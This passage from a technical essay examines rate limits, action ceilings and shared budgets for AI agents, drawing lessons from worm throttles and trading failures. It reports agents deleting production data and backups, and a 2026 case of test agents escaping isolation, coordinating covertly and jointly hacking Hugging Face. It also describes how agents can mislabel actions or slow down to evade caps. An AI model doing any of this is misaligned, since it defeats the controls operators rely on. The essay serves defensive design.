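Multiplying the number of actions by h also assumes that actions don't make each other worse. At PocketOS, the agent deleted both the database and its backups, according to Smith. A company that loses only its database might lose a day's work, and one that loses only its backups can make new ones, but losing both could destroy its records for good. An operator who estimated the harm from each deletion separately, assuming that the other copy would survive, would greatly underestimate the total loss.

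We can repair the bound by defining h as the most *additional* harm that one action can do, whatever the agent has done before. The total harm is then a sum of additions that are each no larger than h. But this makes h much larger, since it now includes the harm of deleting the last remaining copy. It would be better to keep the backups where the agent's credentials, and any others it might find, can't reach them. The agent could then destroy at most the work done since the last backup.

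Harm can also continue after the agent has stopped. If the shop's agent emails an outsider the password to the payment company's system, the counter records one short message. The outsider can then issue refunds directly, without passing through the enforcement point. The response time must then be measured until the shop changes the password, and the shop's own r no longer measures how fast it is losing money.

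Some losses are permanent however quickly the operator reacts. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, which had taken months of work. The producers could pay editors to redo the edit, but not in time for the planned release.

Operators can make some actions reversible by delaying their effect. If the shop holds each refund for 24 hours and can cancel it during that time, an attack that the bookkeeper stops after 6.5 hours loses the shop no money. For response times longer than a day, the bound becomes h × (b + r × (T − 24)), with T in hours. The delay then saves $48,000 however long the attack lasts, which is most of the loss if the shop notices on the second day but only about 1% of it after 90 days. The drawback is that every honest customer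 waits an extra day. Delay also works for deleting files, since a system can move them to a holding area and erase them a month later. It can't work for disclosures, because nobody can cancel a message that a stranger has already read.

### A ceiling on each action and on the total

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* proposes *bounded action authority* to address unlimited h. It combines the two ceilings from the shop's earlier settings, $200 on a single refund and $3,000 on all refunds in any 24 hours. The ceiling on each action keeps h finite, and the ceiling on the total limits the loss however many actions the agent takes.

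With both ceilings, the shop can lose at most $270,000 in 90 days, down from $4.3 million under the bucket alone. To reach that maximum, the agent would have to stop serving honest customers, who would presumably complain. A breach triggers a halt and review, but a patient thief can avoid both by keeping the total just under $3,000, and the loss then grows every day until someone detects it by other means.

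The paper recommends sending larger actions to a person, because automatically denying them would hurt a customer who is owed $250, and automatically executing them could hurt the shop. It also recommends a lower ceiling for an agent that carries out its own decisions than for one that only drafts actions for a person to confirm.

The same approach can cover actions that have no price. The paper suggests that an institution score actions such as suspending an account or changing how data is shared on its own severity scale. If a company scored deleting a production database above the ceiling, its agent could never do so without approval, however often it asked. This would have stopped the July 2025 deletion if the enforcement point had controlled every route to the database. But the protection would have come almost entirely from requiring approval for that kind of action, not from counting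 actions.

The paper gives the reasoning for bounded action authority but does not test the approach. Its evidence is that companies have had to honour commitments their chatbots made outside their intended role. This shows that the problem exists, but not how well the two ceilings would solve it.

### Weighting actions by severity

A severity scale also lets an operator put different kinds of action under one budget, with severe actions using it up faster than mild ones. Suppose the shop gives its agent 3,000 points a day. A refund uses one point per dollar, and sending a message that contains a customer's record uses five points. The shop could assign fewer points to actions it can reverse, but this is safe only if it would notice a harmful action in time to reverse it. If a bank lets the shop recall a refund within 30 days and the shop takes 81 days to detect fraud, the shop should treat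 the refund as irreversible when assigning points.

Someone has to set these caps. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that accountable people must decide in advance which actions are reversible, which need prior review and which an agent may never take, and must record these decisions and revisit them as conditions change. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* adds that the team that runs the agent should not set its caps alone. A team whose success depends on satisfied customers has a reason to let the agent issue refunds freely. The paper recommends having independent reviewers check the caps and keeping a record of each version, as it does for the reward function used to train the agent.

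The agent should have no influence over the weights either. *Insuring Every Action* places every action in exactly one of seven classes based on the tool's formal description, not the agent's account of what it is doing, so a hijacked agent can't get a lower price by calling a deletion "routine cleanup". The paper warns, however, that a researcher could still bias the result by choosing labels or loss figures that make very different settings look similar.

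Even an honest reviewer can't tell how harmful an action is from the call alone. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a command to delete user 7731. The same command is harmless if the user's request authorised it, but harmful if the user asked only for a demonstration and the instruction to delete came from text that an attacker had planted. A weight can therefore reflect the worst an action might do, but not whether this particular action is harmful. The shop could improve its weights with facts that the enforcement point can check independently. For example, it could assign one point to sending a record to the email address on the customer's account, and 500 points to sending it anywhere else.

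Mistakes in the weights can allow far more harm than intended. At five points per record, an agent with a budget of 3,000 points a day can send out 600 records. If each disclosure really does $500 of harm, that is $300,000 a day, 100 times what the budget seems to allow. If no action does more than c dollars of harm per point, the total harm is at most c times the budget. The action with the most harm per point determines c. Assigning too many points to other actions doesn't compensate, because an attacker will choose the one with too few. An agent that makes errors at random might spread them over many kinds of action, so its harm per point would be nearer the average.

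Setting a weight too high also causes problems. If every message containing a record used 500 points, the shop's agent could send only six a day and would soon be unable to confirm customers' own delivery addresses to them. The shop can reduce the damage from a wrong weight by giving each kind of action its own limit as well as a share of the common budget. If no more than 20 records a day may go to addresses that aren't on file, and each one loses the shop $500, it can lose at most $10,000 a day that way, even if it has set the weight far too low.

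## What rate limits achieved against computer worms and runaway trading

In the early 2000s, researchers at Hewlett-Packard built a rate limit for computers infected with worms and tested it against a real worm. The evidence from stock markets comes instead from regulators, who have described in detail what two trading firms lost when limits were missing or easy to dismiss.

### The virus throttle

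A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer with little or no human help. An infected computer tries one address after another to find vulnerable machines, and every machine it infects does the same. Antivirus software recognised worms by patterns in their code, called signatures, so someone had to write a new signature for each new worm. A fast worm could do most of its spreading before the signature was ready. In early 2003, the SQL Slammer worm infected an estimated 75,000 machines in 30 minutes.

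Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* (2002) proposed a defence that works without recognising the worm. An infected machine connects to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while an ordinary machine makes fewer connections, mostly to machines it has contacted recently. The "virus throttle" therefore limits only connections to machines that the computer has not contacted recently.

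Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, describe how their version worked:

1. The throttle keeps a list of up to five recently contacted addresses. A connection to an address on the list goes through at once.
2. If the address is not on the list but the list has a free place, the throttle adds the address and lets the connection through.
3. Otherwise the request joins a queue. Once a second the throttle releases the request at the front, along with any others for the same address, and that address replaces the oldest one on the list.
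4. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all new connections from the machine.

Suppose someone opens a web page that loads material from four unfamiliar servers, and the list has one free place. The first connection goes through immediately and the others wait up to three seconds. A worm that tries 120 new addresses a second fills the queue in less than a second.

The same researchers and two colleagues described a trial with real users in the March 2003 issue of Virus Bulletin, a trade magazine. Three people worked with the throttle for two months, and about 98% of their roughly 82,000 connections went through without delay. The longest delay, five seconds, occurred once. The queue never held more than five requests, one-twentieth of the cutoff of 100. Three users is a small sample, but the researchers also ran recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's internal network through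 a simulator, and the throttle flagged none of the legitimate traffic as a worm.

### How quickly the throttle stopped a worm

For the main test, Twycross and Williamson infected a computer on an isolated network with Nimda, a real worm, and with a harmless test worm whose speed they could set. The worms ran in a copy of Windows inside a virtual machine, while the throttle was part of the Linux system underneath, out of their reach. Virus Bulletin warns that a worm might switch off a throttle installed on the machine it has infected.

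| Worm | New connections attempted per second | Time until blocked | Connections that got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 2 | 106.1 seconds | 104 |
| Test worm | 5 | 26.5 seconds | 25 |
| Test worm | 20 | 5.4 seconds | 5 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.9 seconds | 1 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.25 seconds | 1 |
| SQL Slammer | 850 | 0.02 seconds | 0 |

(The researchers' figures for Nimda's speed vary from 120 to 400 attempts a second.)

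Most of these results follow from how fast the throttle's queue fills. A worm that attempts v new connections a second adds v requests to the queue each second, and the throttle releases one, so the queue reaches 100 after about 100/(v − 1) seconds. This gives 100 seconds for a worm that makes two attempts a second and 5.3 seconds for one that makes 20, close to what the researchers measured. Since about one connection gets out each second, the formula also estimates how many machines the worm can contact before the throttle blocks it.

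The throttle shuts off the connection automatically when the backlog of delayed requests suggests a worm. A faster worm builds up that backlog sooner, so it reaches fewer machines. The shop's token bucket, by contrast, lets through the same number of refunds per hour until the bookkeeper notices the fraud.

### Why a slow worm gets through

The formula does not apply when v is 1 or less, because the throttle then releases requests at least as fast as they arrive and the queue never grows. At those rates, each infected computer can contact up to 86,400 new machines a day.

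One attempt a second is enough for a serious outbreak, because every newly infected machine also starts searching. If one address in a thousand belongs to a vulnerable machine, the number of infected machines would at first double about every 12 minutes, and would reach 1,000 in about two hours. Without the throttle, a worm making 120 attempts a second would get there in about a minute. The throttle would give people more time to write a signature, but it wouldn't stop the worm.

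*A Hybrid Quarantine Defense* (Porras, Briesemeister and colleagues, 2004) simulated a similar limit on a network of 1,000 vulnerable computers divided into 100 local networks. Each local network's gateway let every computer contact up to ten outside addresses per unit of time and dropped any further attempts. The limit slowed worms that tried 100 or 1,000 addresses per unit of time, but it did not slow a worm that tried ten.

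The gateways also did almost nothing against worms that aimed 90% of their attempts at the local network, no matter how fast the worms were, because most of those attempts never passed through a gateway and so were never counted.

The researchers then combined the limit with a warning system, in which gateways alerted one another to suspected attacks and began blocking traffic once they received enough alerts. The warnings alone took effect against the fastest worm that chose its targets at random only after it had infected about 80% of the computers. When the rate limit also slowed the worm, the gateways had time to block it before it infected a significant number of computers.

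Combining the rate limit with warnings worked slightly worse than warnings alone against the medium-speed worm. The rate limit stopped many of the infection attempts that would have set off alerts, so the gateways had less evidence of an attack. Porras and colleagues suggest treating each breach of the rate limit as an alert. An operator who caps an AI agent could similarly report refused actions to whoever monitors the agent.

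### When only some machines have the throttle

A throttle protects other machines from infection, not the one it runs on, so its value depends on how many other machines have one. Twycross and Williamson tested this by releasing the Nimda worm on a network of 16 computers, ten times for each level of coverage.

| Machines with the throttle | Spread of the worm | Worm traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 16 infected in just over 20 minutes | Full |
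| 25% | No slower | Down by about a quarter |
| 50% | No slower | Down by more than half |
| 75% | About half infected after 20 minutes | About 10% of full |
| 100% | No spread | None |

Traffic fell roughly in proportion to the share of machines throttled, because each throttled machine sent little traffic once infected. The worm's spread did not fall in the same way, because with half the machines throttled, the other eight could still make hundreds of attempts a second between them, which was plenty to find 16 computers. The share that must be throttled to slow the worm might be different on a larger network, where vulnerable machines are harder to find.

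Porras and colleagues cite research suggesting that limits on the internet's backbone routers, where traffic converges, could slow a worm about as much as a throttle on every computer and would be much easier to install. The gateways that count AI agents' tool calls have the same advantage.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital lost over $460 million because its software kept buying and selling shares that nobody had ordered. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

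Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. The router still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the router once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without checking whether the old code still worked.

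In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened on August 1, the new type of order activated the old code on that server. Without its counter, the code kept sending orders to the exchanges after the customers' orders had been filled.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. The average trade involved only about 100 shares and lost about $115, so a check on individual trades would have found little wrong with most of them. The harm came from making some 1,500 trades a second, and a cap should be best at preventing that kind of harm.

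Knight capped the price of each order, but the cap did not apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. It also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but the limit was not connected to the router. Staff were supposed to watch the account on a screen that did not display the limit, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million in less than a second.

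The SEC found that Knight also had no check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a check could have caught the problem almost immediately, since no customer had asked for millions of trades. Some of Knight's trading groups had limits on the shares they could hold, but these limits did not count orders that were still outstanding. The $5,000 cap in AWS's example has the same flaw, because it counted only completed transfers.

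Knight's engineers made things worse. The firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair the router while it was trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

Knight was already legally required to have limits. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. Most of the rule had been in effect for a year when Knight's router failed.

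The rule requires controls reasonably designed to block two sorts of order before they reach the market. The first is any order that would take a customer or the broker over a preset total credit or capital limit. The second is an order that looks like a mistake, because it duplicates another or because its price or size is out of bounds, either by itself or together with other orders over a short period. The broker chooses the limits. It must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

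Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied. But it had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, and hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, less than 3% of what it had already lost because the limits were missing. The case was the first that the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

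### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered 58 million as the number of units. Each unit was worth over $7,000, so the order was to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes how the bank's systems handled the order.

| Stage | Stopped | Remaining |
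|---|---|---|
| Order as typed | – | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on individual stocks | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Warnings the trader could dismiss | Nothing | $196 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | About $25 billion |

A hard block cancels an order, and the trader can't override it. A soft block only displays a warning. The trader saw a pop-up window with 711 messages, only the first 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which also supervised the bank, 65 of the messages were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader dismissed all the soft ones with one click. A second window displayed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

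The trader had checked one figure on the screen, but it was wrong. The system should have multiplied the number of units by their price, but the price feed was down, so it used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. The soft limit of $100 million on the whole order needed the same missing data, and its warning did not give the order's value.

The hard blocks stopped any sale of more than $2 billion, or 200 million shares, in a single company, but did not limit the total. The 291 sales that passed averaged about $670 million each and added up to $196 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total since 2013, and by the time of the incident it was set at $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have cancelled the entire order. A $4 billion limit would still have allowed a sale nearly 70 times larger than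 the one the trader intended.

The bank was also lucky that its trading software spread the order over the day instead of sending it all at once, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader noticed and cancelled the rest about 14 minutes later. The sales still cost the bank $48 million, and an index of European shares fell by just over 4% while the order was running.

One of the automatic controls suspended trading in a stock if its price moved by 15%. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. The FCA found that the 5% threshold would have suspended more of the order.

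Human monitoring did not help either. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and its replacement did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A separate monitoring system filtered out 226 of 234 notices that the bank's software had suspended part of the order. Its operators emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the sale.

### What carries over to AI agents

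These cases support two choices an operator might make for an AI agent. The shop should enforce its $3,000 limit at the last point before money leaves, since Knight had controls earlier in its system that could not catch a fault in the router. The agent's supervisor should also not be able to dismiss that limit with a click. The evidence is stronger for what happens without such limits than for how often they work, because regulators investigate disasters and rarely write about typing errors that a hard block stopped.

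But none of these systems tried to get around the limits. Nimda kept searching at full speed while the throttle's queue filled up, and Knight's router kept sending orders at the same pace whether or not anyone was watching. As Porras and colleagues point out, a worm can avoid a rate limiter just by slowing down. A worm's programmer would have to plan for this in advance, whereas an AI agent can read an error message, work out that it has reached a limit, and change its behaviour during the same task. An attacker steering the agent can do the same. Halting a machine when its backlog grows, as the throttle does, would work well on an agent stuck in a loop, but it would not stop a thief who worked slowly enough to avoid a backlog.

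Normal behaviour was also easier to describe for office computers than it is for agents. Williamson and Parry write in *Virus throttling for instant messaging* that throttling works well if a spreading virus produces traffic significantly different from normal traffic. Even in 2003, some machines didn't meet this condition. Virus Bulletin lists web crawlers and network scanners among the exceptions, because they normally contact many new machines quickly. An AI agent that reads hundreds of websites to answer a question would produce much the same traffic.

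For email, the researchers suggested allowing one new address every ten minutes, or 144 a day. The shop's agent handles 400 conversations a day, mostly with different customers. If it answered them by email, its queue would reach 100 in less than ten hours, and the throttle would shut down the refund desk on an ordinary day.

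## Caps across many agents and accounts

A busy shop might run 30 copies of its refund agent, each doing as much daily work as the single agent did. Suppose each copy's only limit is its own bucket of 20 refunds, which refills at 10 an hour. Each copy can lose the shop $17,000 in the 6.5 hours before the bookkeeper intervenes, so an attacker who takes over all 30 can cost it $510,000 without any copy exceeding its limit.

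Separate limits also leave more unused room than one limit on the total. Each of the 30 agents issues about 40 honest refunds a day, or about 1,200 in all. If claims arrive independently, a limit of about 60 per agent covers nearly every day, and the 30 limits add up to 1,800. But the total rarely exceeds 1,300, because one agent's busy day often falls on another's quiet day. (Both 60 and 1,300 are about three standard deviations above the average.) On an average day, an attacker could therefore add about 600 refunds under the separate limits, but only about 100 under a single limit of 1,300.

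### How agents multiply their allowance

An agent can enlarge the fleet on its own by starting sub-agents to do parts of its task. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of AI models on accounting work, Claude Fable 5 started sub-agents in 89% of its runs, averaging 4.9 per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the models that averaged 0.4 or fewer. The researchers attribute heavy delegation to the models' preferences, not to better results.

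If every sub-agent received a fresh copy of its parent's budget, a $10 cap on a task would let Fable 5 spend up to $59 on average, compared with $14 or less for Gemini. Switching from Gemini to Fable 5 could therefore quadruple the real limit.

An agent can get around a per-account cap by using several accounts. If a payment company allows each account 10 refunds an hour, an agent with five accounts can issue 50.

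### Charging the person responsible

The remedy for extra accounts is to count every action against the person or organisation behind the agent. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that spend money, arranges agents in a tree with a human at the root. A sub-agent can start only after the human signs its certificate and spending policy. Its limits come out of its parent's remaining budget, and every payment it makes also counts against the parent's budget. Requests for review go to the human, so a parent agent can't approve its sub-agent's spending.

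The shop could follow the same principle by counting all its agents' refunds together, whichever login they use. This is harder for an outside company, which may not know that 50 accounts belong to one person. It could tie limits to a verified business or a payment card, but a determined fraudster can obtain several of those. A provider also can't count what an agent spends elsewhere, so the shop has to add up the total itself. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) notes that AWS's session budgets can't limit a total that spans several providers.

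### Budgets that sub-agents inherit

The basic rule for sub-agents is that a parent's budget must cover its own spending plus all the budgets it gives its children. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that this rule keeps the whole tree within the first agent's budget. An agent without children stays within its own budget. If every child does so, the rule keeps the parent and its children together within the parent's budget, and the same argument applies at each level up to the first agent. Retries don't break the proof because they draw on the same budgets.

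Budgets can't be copied the way permissions can. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that two child agents can hold the same permission without either gaining wider powers, but if both hold the same last dollar, they can spend two dollars between them. *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, therefore subtracts a child's allowance from its parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent could add $500 to its own allowance by giving a child −$500.

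In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) has each child agent inherit its parent's limits and the amount the parent has already used. If a parent has used $2,000 of a $3,000 budget, a hijacked child can spend at most $1,000. Muruaga proves that a score of the damage an agent could do never rises from one agent to the next along a chain. But three siblings that each inherit the same $2,000 of past spending could each spend the remaining $1,000, unless they also share a running total.

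Khan compared several ways to budget for three sub-agents that each had one model call to make. One was the faulty method of checking a shared total and updating it in separate steps. Each call cost 23 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent), but the software had to allow for an estimated 31.

| Arrangement | Total cap | Calls admitted | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, with separate check and update | 60 | 3 | 69 |
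| Shared, with each estimate reserved first | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Split equally | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Split equally | 100 | 3 | 69 |

The faulty version overspent in all 30 trials, but the model ran with its randomness turned off, so this was close to repeating one trial 30 times. Splitting the 60 units equally kept spending within the cap, but no sub-agent had enough for even one call. Sharing the units wastes less, because if the refused sub-agents had tried again after the first one finished, 37 units would have remained, enough for one more call.

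### Dividing $3,000 among three sub-agents

Suppose the shop recalls three products and gives a coordinating agent $3,000 to settle the claims, which the agent expects to average $50 each. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) suggests keeping a reserve, typically 10–15%, and dividing the rest equally or in proportion to the expected work. The coordinator keeps $300 and divides the other $2,700 among the products in proportion to the number of claims it expects for each.

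| Sub-agent | Claims expected | Budget | Actually spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettles | 30 | $1,500 | $1,100 |
| Toasters | 15 | $750 | $750 |
| Lamps | 9 | $450 | $650 |

An equal split would have given each sub-agent $900, enough for only 18 of the 30 kettle claims, and left half the lamp budget unused. Under the proportional split, the kettle sub-agent finishes with $400 left and returns it, raising the reserve to $700. The lamp sub-agent then runs out with four claims left and draws another $200 from the reserve. The three spend $2,500 in all, leaving $500. The total can't exceed $3,000 however the coordinator moves the money.

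The kettle sub-agent must settle any refunds that timed out before it returns its $400. Zhu and Wang describe what can happen otherwise. A coordinator lets workers A and B make one payment each. B pays. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost, so the coordinator assumes A has failed and gives A's allowance to B. B pays again, and then A's first payment goes through, making three payments on a budget for two. Zhu and Wang would keep A's allowance locked until the payment system confirms that A's payment did not happen and can no longer happen. If that confirmation never comes, the allowance stays locked permanently.

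Ye and Tan tested their rules on 50 research tasks, each with three agents, and the agents' allocated budgets never added up to more than the total budget. But one agent with a 40,000-token budget used 56,000 tokens before the monitor halted it, because the monitor counted tokens only after each call.

### Agent, team and system limits

The shop can also divide its 30 agents into three teams of ten and give each agent, each team and the whole system its own token bucket. The enforcement point issues a refund only if the buckets for the agent, its team and the system all have a token, and it removes one from each in a single operation. If any of the three is empty, it removes none.

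| Level | Bucket size | Refill per hour | Average honest refunds per hour | Largest loss in 6.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20 | 10 | 1.7 | $17,000 |
| One team | 50 | 40 | 17 | $62,000 |
| All 30 agents | 100 | 100 | 50 | $150,000 |

A hijacked agent can still lose $17,000, but an attacker who takes over all 30 agents can now steal only $150,000 instead of $510,000. The system can still issue twice the average number of legitimate refunds.

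The shop should also limit the number of agents. A shared refund budget stops extra agents from issuing extra refunds, but they can still do more of anything the shop forgot to budget, such as reading customer records, and someone has to find and stop them all. Limiting the depth of delegation is not enough. AESP allows five levels by default, and if every agent could start ten others, those levels would hold 111,110 sub-agents. In AESP, the human signature prevents this. The shop could instead allow at most 40 agents at once and 100 new ones a day. Without the daily limit, an agent could keep replacing finished sub-agents with new ones.

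### When copies fail together

Thirty separate budgets spread the risk well only if the agents fail independently. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance on any day of a fault that costs $17,000. If the faults are independent, at least one agent fails on 26% of days, but five or more fail on the same day only about once in 240 years. If all 30 agents share the same fault, they fail together on 1% of days, or three or four times a year, and the shop loses $510,000 each time. The average loss is $5,100 a day in both cases.

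Failures among copies of one model are probably closer to shared than independent. The copies have the same instructions, an update reaches all of them at once, and a planted instruction that works on one will probably work on others. Using models from several companies may help less than hoped. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with models from Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

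If the losses of n agents each have standard deviation σ and every pair has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total is σ√(n + n(n − 1)ρ). For 30 independent agents, that is about 5.5σ. With a correlation of 0.8, it is about 27σ, close to the 30σ for agents that always fail together.

Errors on forecasts may not predict errors on refunds, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that models can appear more similar than they are merely because some questions are hard for all of them. That second problem matters much less for setting a cap than for judging whether the models think alike, since a fraud that fools all 30 agents costs the shop the same amount whether the agents share a weakness or the fraud is just hard to spot.

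Correlated losses can also spread between organisations. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* describes how, in August 2007, one or more large investment funds had to sell quickly. Other funds with similar strategies also lost money, although nobody managed them jointly. In a synthetic simulation, the same paper found that crowding into similar trades raised the risk of joint losses from 39.2% to 79.3%. A fund's own limits can't cover other funds' trades, just as the shop's limits can't cover refunds by a competitor that uses the same model.

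### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

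The 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly 12 per agent per day. By comparison, the shop's refund agent sends 1,200 messages on an ordinary day. A limit on each agent would have restrained the most active ones, including a coordinator that handed out hundreds of assignments, but most of the others could have stayed below it. A limit on the combined total could have been close to zero, since the agents weren't supposed to communicate at all. To enforce it, OpenAI would have had to count messages and files where the agents were exchanging them.

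Individual budgets did not limit the group's work either. Some agents had enough budget to run for many days. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary under the same title, describes how the agent that started the exchange passed its work to another with the same task and a larger budget. Agents with little budget left agreed to risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Together, the agents achieved things that Wijk and colleagues believe none could have achieved alone. Multiplying one agent's possible harm by the number of agents can therefore underestimate the harm a cooperating group could do.

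The agents' behaviour was also highly correlated. Over 90% of the 533 agents in contact with the group during the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single internal model. But the agents were also giving one another requests and assignments, so shared dispositions can't fully explain the correlation.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't learn of the break-in until a week after it happened. If the shop took a week to notice that all 30 of its agents were issuing false refunds, separate buckets would let them pay out $10.2 million, while the system-wide bucket would limit this to about $3.4 million. The METR and Redwood investigation did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so we can't conclude from it whether a limit on the total would have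 stopped the attack.

### When one agent uses up the shared budget

A shared budget can let one agent block the others. If the shop had only the system-wide bucket, a single looping agent could take all 100 tokens within seconds, and then each new token as it arrived. The other 29 agents would have to turn customers away. An attacker could do this deliberately to harm the shop, even without making any money from the refunds.

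The smaller buckets limit this damage. One hostile agent can take at most 10 of the 100 tokens that arrive each hour. Two entirely hostile teams can take 80, which leaves 20 for the third team, slightly more than the 17 it needs on average. If the shop cut the system's refill to 60 an hour, the largest loss in 6.5 hours would fall from $150,000 to $98,000, but two hostile teams could take every token. The shop could prevent this by reserving 17 tokens an hour for each team, but a quiet team's reserved tokens would go unused while customers of a busier team waited.

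A shared limit is also most likely to obstruct honest work when all the agents are busy for the same reason. If a faulty product triples the shop's claims to 150 an hour, each agent needs only five refunds an hour, well within its own limit. But the shared bucket refills at only 100 refunds an hour, so 50 customers an hour have to wait.

The shared counter must also remain reachable. If two data centres lose contact while each shows one refund left, both may issue it. Zhu and Wang show that a location cut off from the others can safely spend only what the operator set aside for it beforehand. The shop must either divide part of its budget in advance and accept that some will go unused, or stop issuing refunds whenever the connection fails.

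When the system's bucket runs out, staff can use the individual counters to find the cause instead of halting all 30 agents. If ten agents are each issuing 10 refunds an hour and the rest are issuing one or two, the shop can stop those ten and leave the others running.

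## Choosing the limit, and what agents do when they reach it

The shop has so far chosen round numbers for its limits. With records of the agent's past work, it can measure how much the agent does when nothing is wrong, set a limit slightly above that, and count how often the limit would have interrupted that work.

### Setting a number from past use

Suppose the agent also corrects customers' account details, such as delivery addresses. A fraudster could exploit this to redirect parcels. Over several months, the agent made an average of 4 changes an hour, and in 99.9% of hours it made 40 or fewer, so 40 is the 99.9th percentile. If the shop sets a limit of 40 an hour, honest use will exceed it in about one hour in a thousand, or about nine hours a year.

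A hijacked agent could work at that limit all day and make 960 changes, ten times the average of 96 for normal use. The limit is this loose because it has to allow for the busiest hour. But busy hours rarely continue all day, so the shop can set a second limit based on its daily totals. If the busiest day on record had 130 changes, a limit of 150 a day would not have blocked any past changes, and it would cut the attacker's daily maximum from 960 to 150.

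| Limits in force | Most changes in one hour | In one day | In 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 an hour | 40 | 960 | 28,800 |
| 150 a day | 150 | 150 | 4,500 |
| Both | 40 | 150 | 4,500 |

The hourly limit still helps if someone notices the attack quickly, but making it stricter gains little. If the limit were set at the 99th percentile, say 15 changes an hour, the shop would reject legitimate changes in about 88 hours a year instead of nine, and a patient attacker could still make 150 changes a day.

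Estimating a high percentile requires a long record. In a thousand hours, or about six weeks, only one hour on average exceeds the 99.9th percentile, so a single unusual afternoon could determine the limit. Measuring the same percentile for daily totals would take years, so the shop used its busiest day plus a margin. The shop should also check the record for misuse before relying on it, and include any requests that an earlier limit refused.

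The last step is to replay the record against the proposed limit and count how many actions it would have refused. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) published figures that can be used like such a replay in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. They gave two of Google's models the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, and varied the number of searches allowed per question.

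| Searches allowed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: reached the limit | Answered correctly | Gemini 2.5 Flash: reached the limit | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.2% | 10.5% | 42.8% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 12.4% | 14.2% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 12.6% | 2.6% | 10.0% |

A limit of 50 looks right for Pro, but it interrupts Flash on one question in seven. However, interruptions reduce accuracy less than their number suggests. A limit of 30 cut Flash off on 43% of questions but reduced its accuracy by only one percentage point, presumably because Flash would have got most of those questions wrong anyway.

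### Bursts of activity

An agent's average call rate is a poor guide to what it does in any given minute. *Human-Less LLM Serving* cites traces in which the median gap between an agent's requests to its model was close to zero, compared with 2–5 seconds when a person was typing. In the coding sessions that *TraceLab* (2026) studied, 70% of Claude's tool calls finished in under a second, while the 5% that ran longer than a minute took up 92% of the total tool time. Such an agent might make dozens of calls in a minute and then wait several minutes for one program to finish. *AgentLens* (2026) found that agents built with AutoGen, a software framework, tend to make their calls early in a task and run several at once. A per-minute limit based on the daily average would interrupt them at the start of almost every task. With a token bucket, the operator can set the bucket's size from the largest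 legitimate burst and the refill rate from the daily total.

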